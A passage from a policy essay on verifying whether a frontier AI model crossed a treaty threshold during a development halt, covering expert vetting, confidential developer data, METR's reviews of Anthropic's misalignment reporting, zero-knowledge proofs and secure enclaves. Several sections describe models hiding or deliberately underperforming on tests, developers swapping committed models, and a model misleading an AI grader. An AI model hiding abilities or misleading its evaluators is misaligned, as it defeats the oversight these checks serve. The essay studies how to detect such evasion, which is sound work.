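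UNMOVIC's advisory commissioners served as individuals, but some still expressed their countries' views. UNMOVIC also struggled to find experts in the bulk production of biological weapons, because few people had ever done it and nearly all of them came from a handful of states. A state that fears an accurate finding can also object to experienced experts by calling their experience bias. According to de Messieres, some members of the Security Council pressed Blix to keep experienced arms control specialists out to placate Iraq.

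Both commissions also lost documents, some to theft, because they had no good system for registering what came in. A member state supplied their encryption, which had to keep Iraq out. UNMOVIC considered protection against the world's best codebreakers less essential and too expensive. The technical body could not make the same choice, because the United States and China have some of the best codebreakers and would be most interested in its files.

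### Too few cleared experts, and too many with shares

People who can judge a frontier evaluation are also scarce, and few of them seem to hold clearances. Most work for developers or universities, where they rarely need one. Many are foreigners in the country where they work. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, and roughly the same share had taken theirs in the United States. American rules normally reserve clearances for citizens, though a foreigner with rare expertise can get limited access up to the secret level. The June 2026 directive went further and cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from models that some of them had presumably helped to build.

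NATO's rules make an exception for interpreters without a clearance, who may see specific items, even top secret ones, if the work requires a native speaker. A senior official must approve a written justification, and somebody has to brief the interpreter and record what he or she saw. The technical body could treat specialists the same way. An engineer who knows how models hide their abilities might need to see 20 pages of M's answers but not the rest of the file.

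A clearance does not deal with conflicts of interest. Investigators look for debts and unexplained wealth because both may lead to bribery or blackmail. Someone with $3 million of shares in an AI company can explain the wealth and could pass easily, but would lose a lot of money in a halt. The usual remedy is to keep people away from cases about their own employer, which is too weak here because a halt would apply to every frontier developer. A person with shares in M's rival might want to discredit M but would also have a reason to oppose a halt.

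An academic may also depend on a developer for research money or free access to its models, and a government tester may hope to work there later. Some people have the opposite interest because they have campaigned for a halt to AI development or left a company on bad terms. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave a panel of people who know little about frontier models.

The body should set stricter rules for people who decide than for people who advise. The five specialists who judge M's transcripts should own no shares in AI developers, take no money from them, and agree not to work for one for perhaps two years afterwards. The body would have to pay them well for this. A former employee of M's developer could still explain how the model works and answer questions, as long as everyone listening knows about the connection. The body should publish any such financial or work ties, or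 at least a summary if naming the specialists would endanger them.

### Loyalty and safe handling

M's file contains both intelligence and hazardous evidence, and the readers of each need different checks. State B will want its report read only by people who would not pass it to State A. The volunteers' transcripts need readers who would not misuse the laboratory advice or leave it on a laptop, and which government those readers support matters much less.

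A loyalty check can miss someone who would misuse dangerous material. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, held a security clearance. The FBI concluded that he had mailed the letters that killed five people in 2001, but he died before prosecutors could charge him. American law has a separate check for people who work with the most dangerous pathogens. The FBI searches their criminal, immigration and terrorism records, and foreign scientists can pass the check.

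The technical body could use a similar process for M's transcripts. It could ask each country for a limited records check, interview candidates' colleagues, and require training in handling hazardous information. Specialists would always read in pairs, in a room without phones or internet access. A Brazilian virologist might pass easily without a security clearance, but the body should reject even a cleared official who habitually works from home.

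Cyber evidence is more difficult. If the file contained a working attack on widely used software, an expert might take it home out of loyalty to their country, whose intelligence service would want it. The body should therefore let such experts see the attack work on an isolated machine, without giving them the code, and tell the software's maker about the flaw as soon as possible.

### Three ways to choose the readers

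A small permanent staff would be the option closest to UNMOVIC. The technical body would employ perhaps 30 people on long contracts, after their home states and then the body itself had vetted them. They would get to know the files and could start within hours. But their skills would date quickly, because most of the latest methods are inside companies that pay far more. They would also be an obvious target for every large intelligence service. If one of them turned out to be a spy, every earlier finding would come under suspicion.

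Another possibility is to pair experts from rival states, so that an American and a Chinese specialist read the same evidence and both sign the conclusion. Brazil and Argentina, which once had competing nuclear programmes, have had a similar arrangement since the early 1990s, with inspectors from each country visiting the other's sites through a joint agency. A conclusion signed by both rivals would be very persuasive but hard to get, since either government could order its expert to refuse. State B would be unlikely to show its report on the managers to an expert from State A, and a hazardous transcript would reach two governments at once. Other countries might also worry that the two powers had agreed to suppress an inconvenient finding.

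Under the most cautious design, national experts would read only their own side's file and send the technical body a conclusion. State A's experts would read the developer's logs, and State B's would read the managers' messages. No government would have to recognise a foreign clearance, but nobody could compare the files. Suppose the logs show that the developer retrained one version of M in March, and the messages show that the managers were worried about that version. Neither team would know both facts, and the body might wrongly conclude that the managers were worried about the current model.

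For M, the permanent staff could run the trial, and one or two of them could read State B's report as a lead, as at UNMOVIC. The five specialists who then read the transcripts could include one from State A and one from State B, after each passes the check for safe handling. If either refused to sign, the body should publish the disagreement and let the other specialists' conclusion stand, so that neither government could block the finding by ordering its specialist not to sign.

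## How can developers' confidential data be used in a finding?

M's developer holds most of the evidence about M. The technical body can run its own trial, but it needs the developer's records to learn how the company trained M, which version the engineer tested and what went wrong before outsiders began observing. The developer takes real risks by handing over these records, and those risks depend on the kind of record.

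| What the body wants | What it could learn | What the developer fears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights, or access to the running model | What M can do in a trial of the body's own | Theft, or a foreign state seizing a copy |
| Training records, including code, data and compute | Whether M is the version the engineer tested, and whether later training added or removed an ability | Rivals learning how to build an equally good model |
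| Internal test results | Whether staff had already seen the danger | Lawsuits and fines over what managers knew |
| Incident logs | Whether M has caused harm in real use, or helped someone else cause it | Lawsuits, and customers angry that outsiders have read their conversations |

The body can reduce the risk of theft by leaving the weights on the developer's own machines and having its evaluators query M there. The sealed copy that guards against retraining can also stay in the developer's building, on a computer that can be opened only when both sides are present.

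Developers' fear of lawsuits has to be addressed in law. American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an air accident in civil suits for damages, which gives airlines less reason to hide things from its investigators. A halt agreement could protect the body's reports in the same way. Anyone M had harmed could still sue and ask a court for the developer's original records.

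Training records are the hardest to protect, because an expert who has read about a valuable technique can't forget it on leaving the building.

### What inspectors may see in a chemical plant

Chemical companies had similar worries about the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site in another member state. The US government's Chemical Weapons Convention website reproduces the rules in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The accusing state must name the site and explain which obligation it thinks the other state has broken. No inspector may be a national of either country. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive, and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. The inspection may last up to 84 hours, or longer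 if the inspected state agrees.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors and the inspected state negotiate what the inspectors will see, which is called managed access. The state may clear papers off desks, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit the analysis of samples to chemicals on the convention's lists and their breakdown products, so that a company's other ingredients stay secret. If there are too many sensitive buildings to open, the inspectors can pick some at random.

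In return, the inspected state must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a breach of the convention. The inspectors' report must also assess how much access and cooperation they got, so that a state cannot obstruct them and then cite their lack of findings.

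The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the inspectors, governs secrecy after the visit. A state or the OPCW's Director-General can designate the state's information as confidential. Staff must then handle it accordingly, but the state must still demonstrate compliance. Inspectors may ask only for what they need, and some photographs and plans can stay locked up at the plant. The OPCW gives a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to read confidential information about activities on its territory. Staff who leak face discipline, and in serious cases the Director-General can waive their immunity so that a court can try them.

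The OPCW itself is not liable for a leak by its staff. A developer whose training methods are worth billions of dollars would find that hard to accept, so a halt agreement should probably include a compensation fund that the member states pay for.

OPCW inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants under these confidentiality rules. But no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, though governments have accused each other of violations, so nobody knows how managed access would work against a state with something to hide.

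For M, the inspectors could check the developer's list of internal tests in which the model helped staff with laboratory work. They could search the test records on the developer's machines and copy only the matching ones, while the developer kept its training code hidden. This would be less reliable than testing a chemical sample, because a search can miss a test that someone filed under an odd name, while a laboratory instrument can detect a nerve agent however the bottle is labelled. The inspectors would therefore need the right to widen the search and to choose some unrelated records at random.

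The developer might also want to withhold information the inspectors need. Suppose M became good at laboratory advice because of a new training technique. The technique is the developer's most valuable secret and also the best evidence of whether the company's next model will have the same ability. One or two inspectors could read about it on site and report only whether they expect the next model to have the ability.

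The timetable for chemical inspections is much too slow for computer files, so the body would have to order the developer to preserve records before mentioning an inspection.

### Canada's aircraft loans

In a World Trade Organization (WTO) case in the late 1990s, Canada withheld commercial data even after the panel hearing the case had adopted special rules to protect it. Brazil had accused Canada of illegally subsidising exports of regional jets, partly through cheap loans from a state agency, the Export Development Corporation. The panel asked for the terms on which the agency had financed a deal with one customer, ASA, and Canada refused to provide them.

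Canada had proposed the confidentiality rules itself, and the panel had adopted them with one change that Brazil wanted. At the end of the case, each side had to return the other's confidential papers and destroy any hearing recordings that contained confidential information. The European Communities, a third party in the appeal, objected to a requirement that a state keep the papers in a safe at its diplomatic mission and let the other side inspect the safe, because it thought this amounted to giving up the mission's legal immunity.

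In *Canada – Measures Affecting the Export of Civilian Aircraft* (1999), Canada argued that the confidentiality rules did not protect the loan data well enough, and that Brazil had not yet produced enough evidence to require an answer. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected both arguments. It found the complaint about confidentiality odd, since Canada had joined Brazil in asking it to use the same rules for the appeal.

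The judges held that a panel may ask for information before the accuser has made out a case, because it may need that information to decide whether there is one. A government that receives such a request has a legal duty to answer it, because a government free to refuse could take control of the investigation away from the panel. If the government refuses, the panel may infer that the missing information would have hurt the government's case. The judges stressed that this adverse inference must follow reasonably from all the facts, including the refusal, and is not a punishment.

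Canada still won on this point because the panel had decided Brazil's other evidence was too weak to support an inference against Canada. The appeal judges said they might well have decided differently, but the panel had not abused its discretion. Brazil later brought another case, and in 2002 a panel found that some of Canada's aircraft financing was a prohibited subsidy.

This could encourage a developer to withhold the logs and hope for a cautious panel. To discourage that, the halt agreement could require that whenever a developer refuses a safe way to share its data, the body either draws an inference from the refusal or explains in writing why it has not.

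The WTO's ordinary precautions would also be too weak for some AI data. The appeal judges declined to adopt the special rules for the appeal because every member already had a duty of confidentiality, and they kept the panel's confidential papers in a locked cabinet. Those precautions may be enough for the terms of an old loan, but they would not protect a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service. The WTO's ordinary rule on summaries would transfer well, though. A state that files a confidential submission must, if another member asks, supply a summary that can be made public. M's developer could do the same for each confidential record it hands over.

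### What the European Commission can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, including the results of safety tests. If the documents are not enough to judge whether a provider is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's software interface or by other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

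Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires Commission officials, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep the data secure and delete them when they are no longer necessary. A provider therefore cannot refuse a valid request just because the answer is a trade secret. The duty of confidentiality has exceptions taken from EU trade secrets law, which in some circumstances allows people to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. The duty also does not stop authorities from warning each other about a danger.

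Under Article 78, the Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them that gives adequate protection. The article does not mention international bodies. If M's developer were based in France, the Commission might have the logs that the technical body needed but be unsure whether it could pass them on. A halt agreement should settle in advance whether the Commission can share such data with the technical body and whether a developer can object before its data leave the EU.

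### METR and Anthropic's unpublished evidence

Some developers already let an outside group read confidential material and publish a judgement on it. In August 2026 Anthropic produced two versions of a report on the risks of its models, one for the public and a fuller one for internal use. The non-profit evaluator METR read the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, gives METR's opinion of that section. Misalignment here means the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

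Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

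Anthropic may have had good reasons for removing each example, but the public version would have given readers too favourable a view of the monitoring. Whoever edits the technical body's public summaries should therefore check that each one leaves the same overall impression as the full file.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight because it relied only on the internal report. METR had more material for other reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews as well as drafts of its report. For another review in March 2026, METR (2026) read five passages omitted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

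Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, and to its credit did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but did not change its conclusions. Still, reviewers have a reason to write cautiously if they know that a company can block publication and they hope to be invited back.

The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

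In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

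The missing details can matter a great deal near a threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private report put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Under a treaty with a trigger at two, the public wording would have suggested that Anthropic was below it, while the private report would have shown that the answer was very uncertain. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models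 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that private judgements of this sort can support safety standards at all. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the science of losing control of AI is immature and that companies rarely make standard claims an auditor could verify or falsify. An accountant can check confidential accounts against settled rules, but two capable evaluators may disagree about the same confidential evidence on an AI model. Her objection applies more to the specialists' judgement about the dangerous organism than to M, because for M the agreement defines substantial help and the trial measures it.

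Secrets can also leak from an intermediary. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March, and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near misses.

The technical body would need stronger rights than METR has. METR works by agreement with developers, and a company with alarming test results has the least reason to agree. The treaty should grant the body access, and the member states should fund the body. A developer should be able to propose redactions but not impose them.

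### When to refuse a claim of secrecy

A developer's claim of commercial secrecy should never be enough to keep relevant evidence from the technical body, because the developer would then be deciding what evidence the body could use to judge it. Secrecy may be a good reason to let only two inspectors read a document, or to make them read it on site.

Publication needs a stricter test, because disclosure can't be undone once rivals have read the information. The developer should have to identify the exact passage, explain who could use it and how, and say how long the harm would last. Drug companies already face a similar requirement under EU law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice allowed the European Medicines Agency to release a clinical study report from PTC Therapeutics, which had claimed that the whole report was confidential without showing how releasing particular passages would harm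 the company.

The body should reject a confidentiality claim if the information is already public or if the only harm would be embarrassment. It should also refuse to hide the result that the finding depends on, because without it the public could not tell why training had stopped. Anthropic's reason for its November redactions is harder to dismiss, because information that helps other companies build stronger models can increase the danger as well as cost its owner money. Publication would do less immediate harm during a halt, when those companies could not legally train frontier models, but they could keep the information and use it afterwards.

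The technical body could give the final decision on publishing confidential data to a panel of three people from countries without frontier developers, advised by an engineer with security clearance. Neither the developer nor the body's investigators should make that decision, because the investigators will want to publish whatever supports their finding. State A may side with its company, and State B's companies would benefit from a disclosure. At the OPCW, the inspected state can ask for confidential details to be removed from a draft report, but the organisation's own staff decide. The panel should rule within two days and give the developer two more to appeal before anything is published. The finding need not wait for the ruling, because the council can read the disputed passage in private.

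In the engineer's memo, for example, the three might redact the description of the developer's unpublished technique but disclose that managers had shelved a worrying test. The developer would probably object more to the second disclosure, but a rival could not use it to build a better model.

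## Can cryptography or secure hardware prove that a model crossed a threshold?

The inspectors, advocates and specialists described so far have to read secrets before they can vouch for them, and any of these people could leak what they read. Cryptography and secure hardware might let the technical body learn a test result without anyone reading the material behind it.

The goal is to convince a verifier, such as State B, that model M scored at least T on test Q, without revealing M's weights, Q's questions or M's answers. The developer must not see the questions either. Researchers can already do much of this for smaller models and written tests. They cannot do it for the technical body's trial of M, because these methods can only verify what software does, and the trial depends on volunteers working in a laboratory.

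### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer lock in a secret without revealing it. The developer puts M's weights through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 64 characters long. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the weights, or to find a second file with the same fingerprint. If the developer publishes M's fingerprint and later brings a different model, anyone who hashes that model's weights will see that the fingerprints don't match.

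A hash alone does not hide a short secret. If the technical body hashed only the answers to a five-question true-or-false quiz, the developer could hash all 32 possible sets of answers and see which one matched. The body therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and reveals the number only if it later opens the commitment.

A cryptographic commitment shows that a file has not changed since the developer committed to it, but not what the file contains. The developer could commit to a weak model, or to a file that is not a model at all, and nobody could tell from the fingerprint.

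### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags containing the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. If the buckets in all nine pairs match, the tenth pair probably matches too, because Alice could not know which pair he would leave uncounted.

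Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles. Bob doesn't know what that number is, because he never learned how many marbles were already in those two buckets.

For an AI model, the developer proves that the weights behind a published commitment give particular answers to particular questions. The developer's computers run the model, write each step as equations between whole numbers, and commit to the intermediate results. Checking billions of equations would take the verifier too long, so random challenges combine them into a few that will almost certainly fail if any original is false. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that anyone can check such a proof and that it relies on cryptographic assumptions rather than trust in a chip maker.

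The developer has to run the model to produce the proof, so it normally sees the questions. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by making the developer commit to its model before the auditor chooses the questions. The developer can't adapt that model to the test, but the auditor will need new questions for the next model.

### What the proofs cost

Proofs have become much faster in two years. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues proved test results for several kinds of model. Their transformer language model had only 250,000 parameters (weights), and each proof took 46 minutes. At that rate, proving a one-token answer to each of 200 questions would take more than six days.

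In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) generated a proof for a whole 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in about a minute and a half on one graphics processor. The paper also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that works on a model with 401 billion parameters, though the model uses only about 16 billion of them per token.

| System | Parameters | Text covered | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
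| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | One new token | 46 minutes | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024, as reported by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 13 minutes | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 seconds | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 (Solberg) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 93 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, 2026, as described by Solberg | 401 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch | Yes |

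These times are only roughly comparable, because the teams used different hardware and proved different things. Liang and colleagues added up measurements of separate operations instead of timing one complete proof. By default, FlashProve checks only the token that follows each stretch of text. That would suit a multiple-choice test, where each answer is one letter, and proving the answers to 200 questions would take about half an hour on one H100. Sable checks every token of a reply, but its proofs leak a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model.

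*FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that uses fresh randomness to hide the weights in every proof, so a developer could keep using one commitment without gradually leaking information about them. It needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or 32 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much less demanding method, in which the developer commits to a record of the whole computation in milliseconds and then opens a small part of it for checking. But the opened part includes some of the weights, which makes the method a poor fit for M.

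All the large-model systems prove the behaviour of a rounded copy of the model, because proofs work on whole numbers and the original uses decimals. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) estimate in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* that proving the decimal arithmetic directly could take more than 1,200 times as long. Solberg's rounded 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original only 86% of the time. However, rounded versions of two similar models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard knowledge and maths tests.

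Even two points could matter near a threshold, and a developer that chose the rounding method could use it to weaken M. In several large models, Yoon and colleagues found that rounding one kind of calculation caused much of the performance loss, and that rounding it more finely restored almost all of what was lost. The technical body should therefore choose the rounding method itself and check the copy against the original on harmless questions.

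### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read or change it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip uses the key to sign an attestation, a statement that a particular program, identified by its hash, is running in the enclave. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and anyone with the source code can rebuild the program and see whether the hash matches.

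Enclaves slow a model down far less than proofs do. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 1 to 3% when running well-configured models on Nvidia's B200 processors, and 10 to 13% when training them. Both work for Confidential.ai, which specialises in this technology, and they did not test its security. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a slowdown of 4 to 8% on the older H100. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same text.

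An enclave also lets the developer submit M and the technical body submit the questions without either seeing the other's file. This fits the goal better than a zero-knowledge proof, as long as both sides trust the hardware.

### A 200-question test, step by step

Suppose the technical body has 200 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, and the agreement sets a threshold of 60%, or 120 correct answers.

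1. Both sides read the source code of a small program that will ask M the questions, mark the answers and output one signed sentence. Each side builds the program and calculates its hash. They have to trust their own programmers to notice a flaw, such as a hidden instruction to copy the questions.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to M. The body then publishes one to the questions and answers, so that it can't switch to an easier test if it dislikes the result. Both sides have to trust the hash function, which is the safest assumption in the protocol. State B also has to trust that the developer committed to the real M.
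3. The operator starts the enclave. The chip signs an attestation that contains the program's hash, a new encryption key and a random number from each side, which shows that nobody is replaying an old attestation. Both sides now have to trust the manufacturer, because anyone with its signing keys could forge an attestation on an ordinary computer.
4. Each side encrypts its file with the new key and sends it in. The program hashes both files and stops if either fails to match its commitment. The developer and the body have to trust the chip to keep the machine's owner out.
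5. The program asks M the questions at settings agreed in advance, with no network connection, and marks the answers. Everyone has to trust the specialists who wrote the answer key, since nobody will see a question that they got wrong and M got right.
6. The program outputs "The committed model scored at or above 60% on the committed test", adds both fingerprints, signs the sentence and erases everything else. Both sides have to trust that no other information escaped, for example through the time the program took. Making every run last exactly two hours would deal with that.

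A yes or no doesn't show how close the result was. The 200 questions are a sample of all those the body could have asked. A model that would get 57% of the full set right has about a one in five chance of reaching 60% on the sample. The program could instead report "too close to call" for any score between 53% and 67%, and the body could then run a longer test.

### Two trials of the method

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system much like this one, designed to publish its results in a public log. They used Amazon enclaves that had no graphics processors, so their model, a compressed Llama with 8 billion parameters, produced fewer than two tokens a second. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents for a less compressed version on an ordinary graphics processor. Newer enclaves that include graphics processors avoid most of that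 cost.

The compression is a more lasting concern. The compressed version of Llama in the enclave scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the fuller version scored 58.9%. If the threshold had been 55%, the finding would have depended on which version the auditors tested.

The closest trial to the case of M is *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), which tested a company's secret model on another organisation's secret questions. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the questions came from an unused reserve of AILuminate, a set of safety tests. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, encrypted the questions and graded the answers. The team also ran a similar test with Singapore's AI safety institute.

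Google did not want to reveal all the code that runs its model. Trask and colleagues' partial solution is to let a company hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. Rewriting Gemini's code to fit this rule would have taken too long, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google also ran the data centre and the service that checked the attestation. AVERI could accept this arrangement because it mainly wanted to stop its questions from leaking into Google's training data, but a rival government probably could not.

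Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing costs. Their model ran on a single H100, and they have not yet extended their method to the many linked processors that a frontier model needs.

### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. If a treaty required countries to dismantle warheads, inspectors would need to confirm that each object was a real warhead without learning its design. Many proposals use an information barrier, a computer that processes all the detector's measurements but shows the inspector only a green or red light. According to Glaser and colleagues, such devices are hard to certify. The host country worries that the computer will leak its secrets, and the inspector worries that somebody has rigged the light. An enclave that outputs one sentence is hard to certify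 for the same reasons.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) describes a method that avoids recording the secret. It requires a reference warhead that inspectors already accept as genuine. The host secretly loads two sets of neutron detectors with a negative image of that warhead. The inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the reference and which on the object under test, and neutrons then pass through each object into its detectors. A genuine warhead adds the matching positive image, so the two cancel out and leave an even grey. If the host has removed some plutonium, the difference shows.

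A cheating host could load one set of detectors with a negative made to match a fake warhead, but would have to guess which set the inspector would use on it. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. In simulations, an earlier version could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a physical demonstration using detectors without electronics, which leaves less for either side to tamper with.

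Models are easier to compare than warheads in one way, because identical files have identical fingerprints. But one more minute of training would change M's fingerprint completely and leave the model just as dangerous. A finding should therefore cover models derived from M as well as the file the body tested.

There is also no reference model that everyone accepts as dangerous, so testers have to measure agreed attributes, such as a score on a set of questions. Glaser and colleagues warn that once both sides have agreed on the attributes of a warhead, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed.

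### What a valid result leaves unproved

South and colleagues concede that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself." For example, M's high scores on written questions did not show whether it was dangerous. Righetti would give more weight to a failure on such questions than to a pass.

A failure is much easier to fake than a pass. A developer that has never seen the questions will struggle to make a weak model pass, but it can easily train a strong one to answer badly. The technical body can therefore treat a verified pass as a good reason to run a trial, but it should not clear a model because of a verified failure alone. To make faking harder, it could have the enclave train a copy of M on similar questions with correct answers before the test, which may bring out suppressed abilities.

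The committed model may not be the one the company uses. South and colleagues suggest challenging a company to prove that a particular answer came from the committed weights. If the company used another model for 5% of its answers, 60 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of detecting it. But the body can challenge only answers it knows about, and a company could keep a stronger model for its own staff.

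Multiple-choice answers are simple to grade. Written laboratory advice needs either human graders, who would then see dangerous material, or another AI model, which M might mislead. Putting an AI grader in the enclave keeps the answers secret, but the body should first compare the grader's marks with those of specialists on other models' answers.

The hardware is the biggest problem between rivals. Trask and colleagues argue that the owner of a machine and the manufacturer of its chips would have to collude to defeat an enclave. That reassures a company that rents computers from Google. But Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so if the test took place in an American data centre, Chinese officials might suspect that the US government could pressure both the owner and the manufacturer.

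Moving the machine to China would worry American officials instead, because a state that held the machine could take as long as it liked to attack the hardware. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave, and Scher and Thiergart warn that today's AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

The two sides could run the test on chips from different manufacturers and accept the result only if both machines agreed, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that a single broken enclave would then be enough to leak the model and the questions. It would be better to keep the machine in a neutral building with guards from both countries, though this wouldn't help if the manufacturer had built in a weakness.

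A zero-knowledge proof could settle some of the remaining doubts. The body could first use the enclave to get a quick result while keeping the questions secret. If State B disputed the score, the body could show the questions to the developer and require a proof that the committed M gave those answers. State B would no longer have to trust the chip about the score, but the body would have to retire the questions.

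Running M in an enclave during the trial would also prevent the developer from swapping the model or reading the volunteers' prompts, and the evaluators from copying the weights. The technical body could then include M's fingerprint in its public statement, so that other states would know exactly which model it had tested.

### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

Anyone who doubts the signed sentence will want to see more. State B might ask for M's answers, State A for the questions, and both for the code. South and colleagues describe the choice of how much to disclose in their own system. If a developer publishes a proof for every answer, outsiders can look for problems that the original test missed, but a competitor could use the same answers to train a copycat model. Publishing only the score avoids that risk but gives outsiders much less to check.

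A single yes-or-no output from an enclave reveals almost nothing about the sensitive files behind it. But if the body could repeat the test with any threshold, eight runs would be enough to find M's exact score out of 200. A developer allowed to submit dummy models with fixed answers could gradually work out the answer key. The agreement should therefore allow one run for each pair of commitments, limit how many models and tests each side may submit, and record every run in a public log.

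A narrow output also hides mistakes. If the specialists had marked 30 of the 200 questions wrongly, the enclave would still produce a valid signature. The body could adapt Bob's method with the buckets to check for such mistakes. It would write 400 questions and commit to all of them. After the developer had committed to M, vetted specialists from State A would read 200 questions drawn at random, and the enclave would use the rest. If 40 of the 400 had wrong answers, the specialists would find about 20 of them and could object before the test began. They might leak the questions they had read, but the developer could no longer change the committed model, and the body would not use those questions again.

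## How can states without strong intelligence services judge a great power's evidence?

An enclave's signed result might convince State B, which has engineers who can inspect the program and assess the chips. Most countries have few such people. Suppose State C has no frontier developer, and its small intelligence service mostly monitors neighbouring countries. Its hospitals use M, and it has a seat on the council that must vote on the finding, but so far it has read only the two-page summary.

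In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body. Institutions in those two countries produced 94 of that year's 107 notable models. The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Even government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

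The countries with the best evidence are also the competitors with the most at stake in a halt, so State C should discount their claims. A conclusion signed by specialists from both States A and B would be more convincing, unless both states want to keep others out of AI development. State C therefore also needs some evidence that neither of them controls.

### Data, skill and access

State C depends on other countries for raw data, for the skill to interpret the data, and for access to the models.

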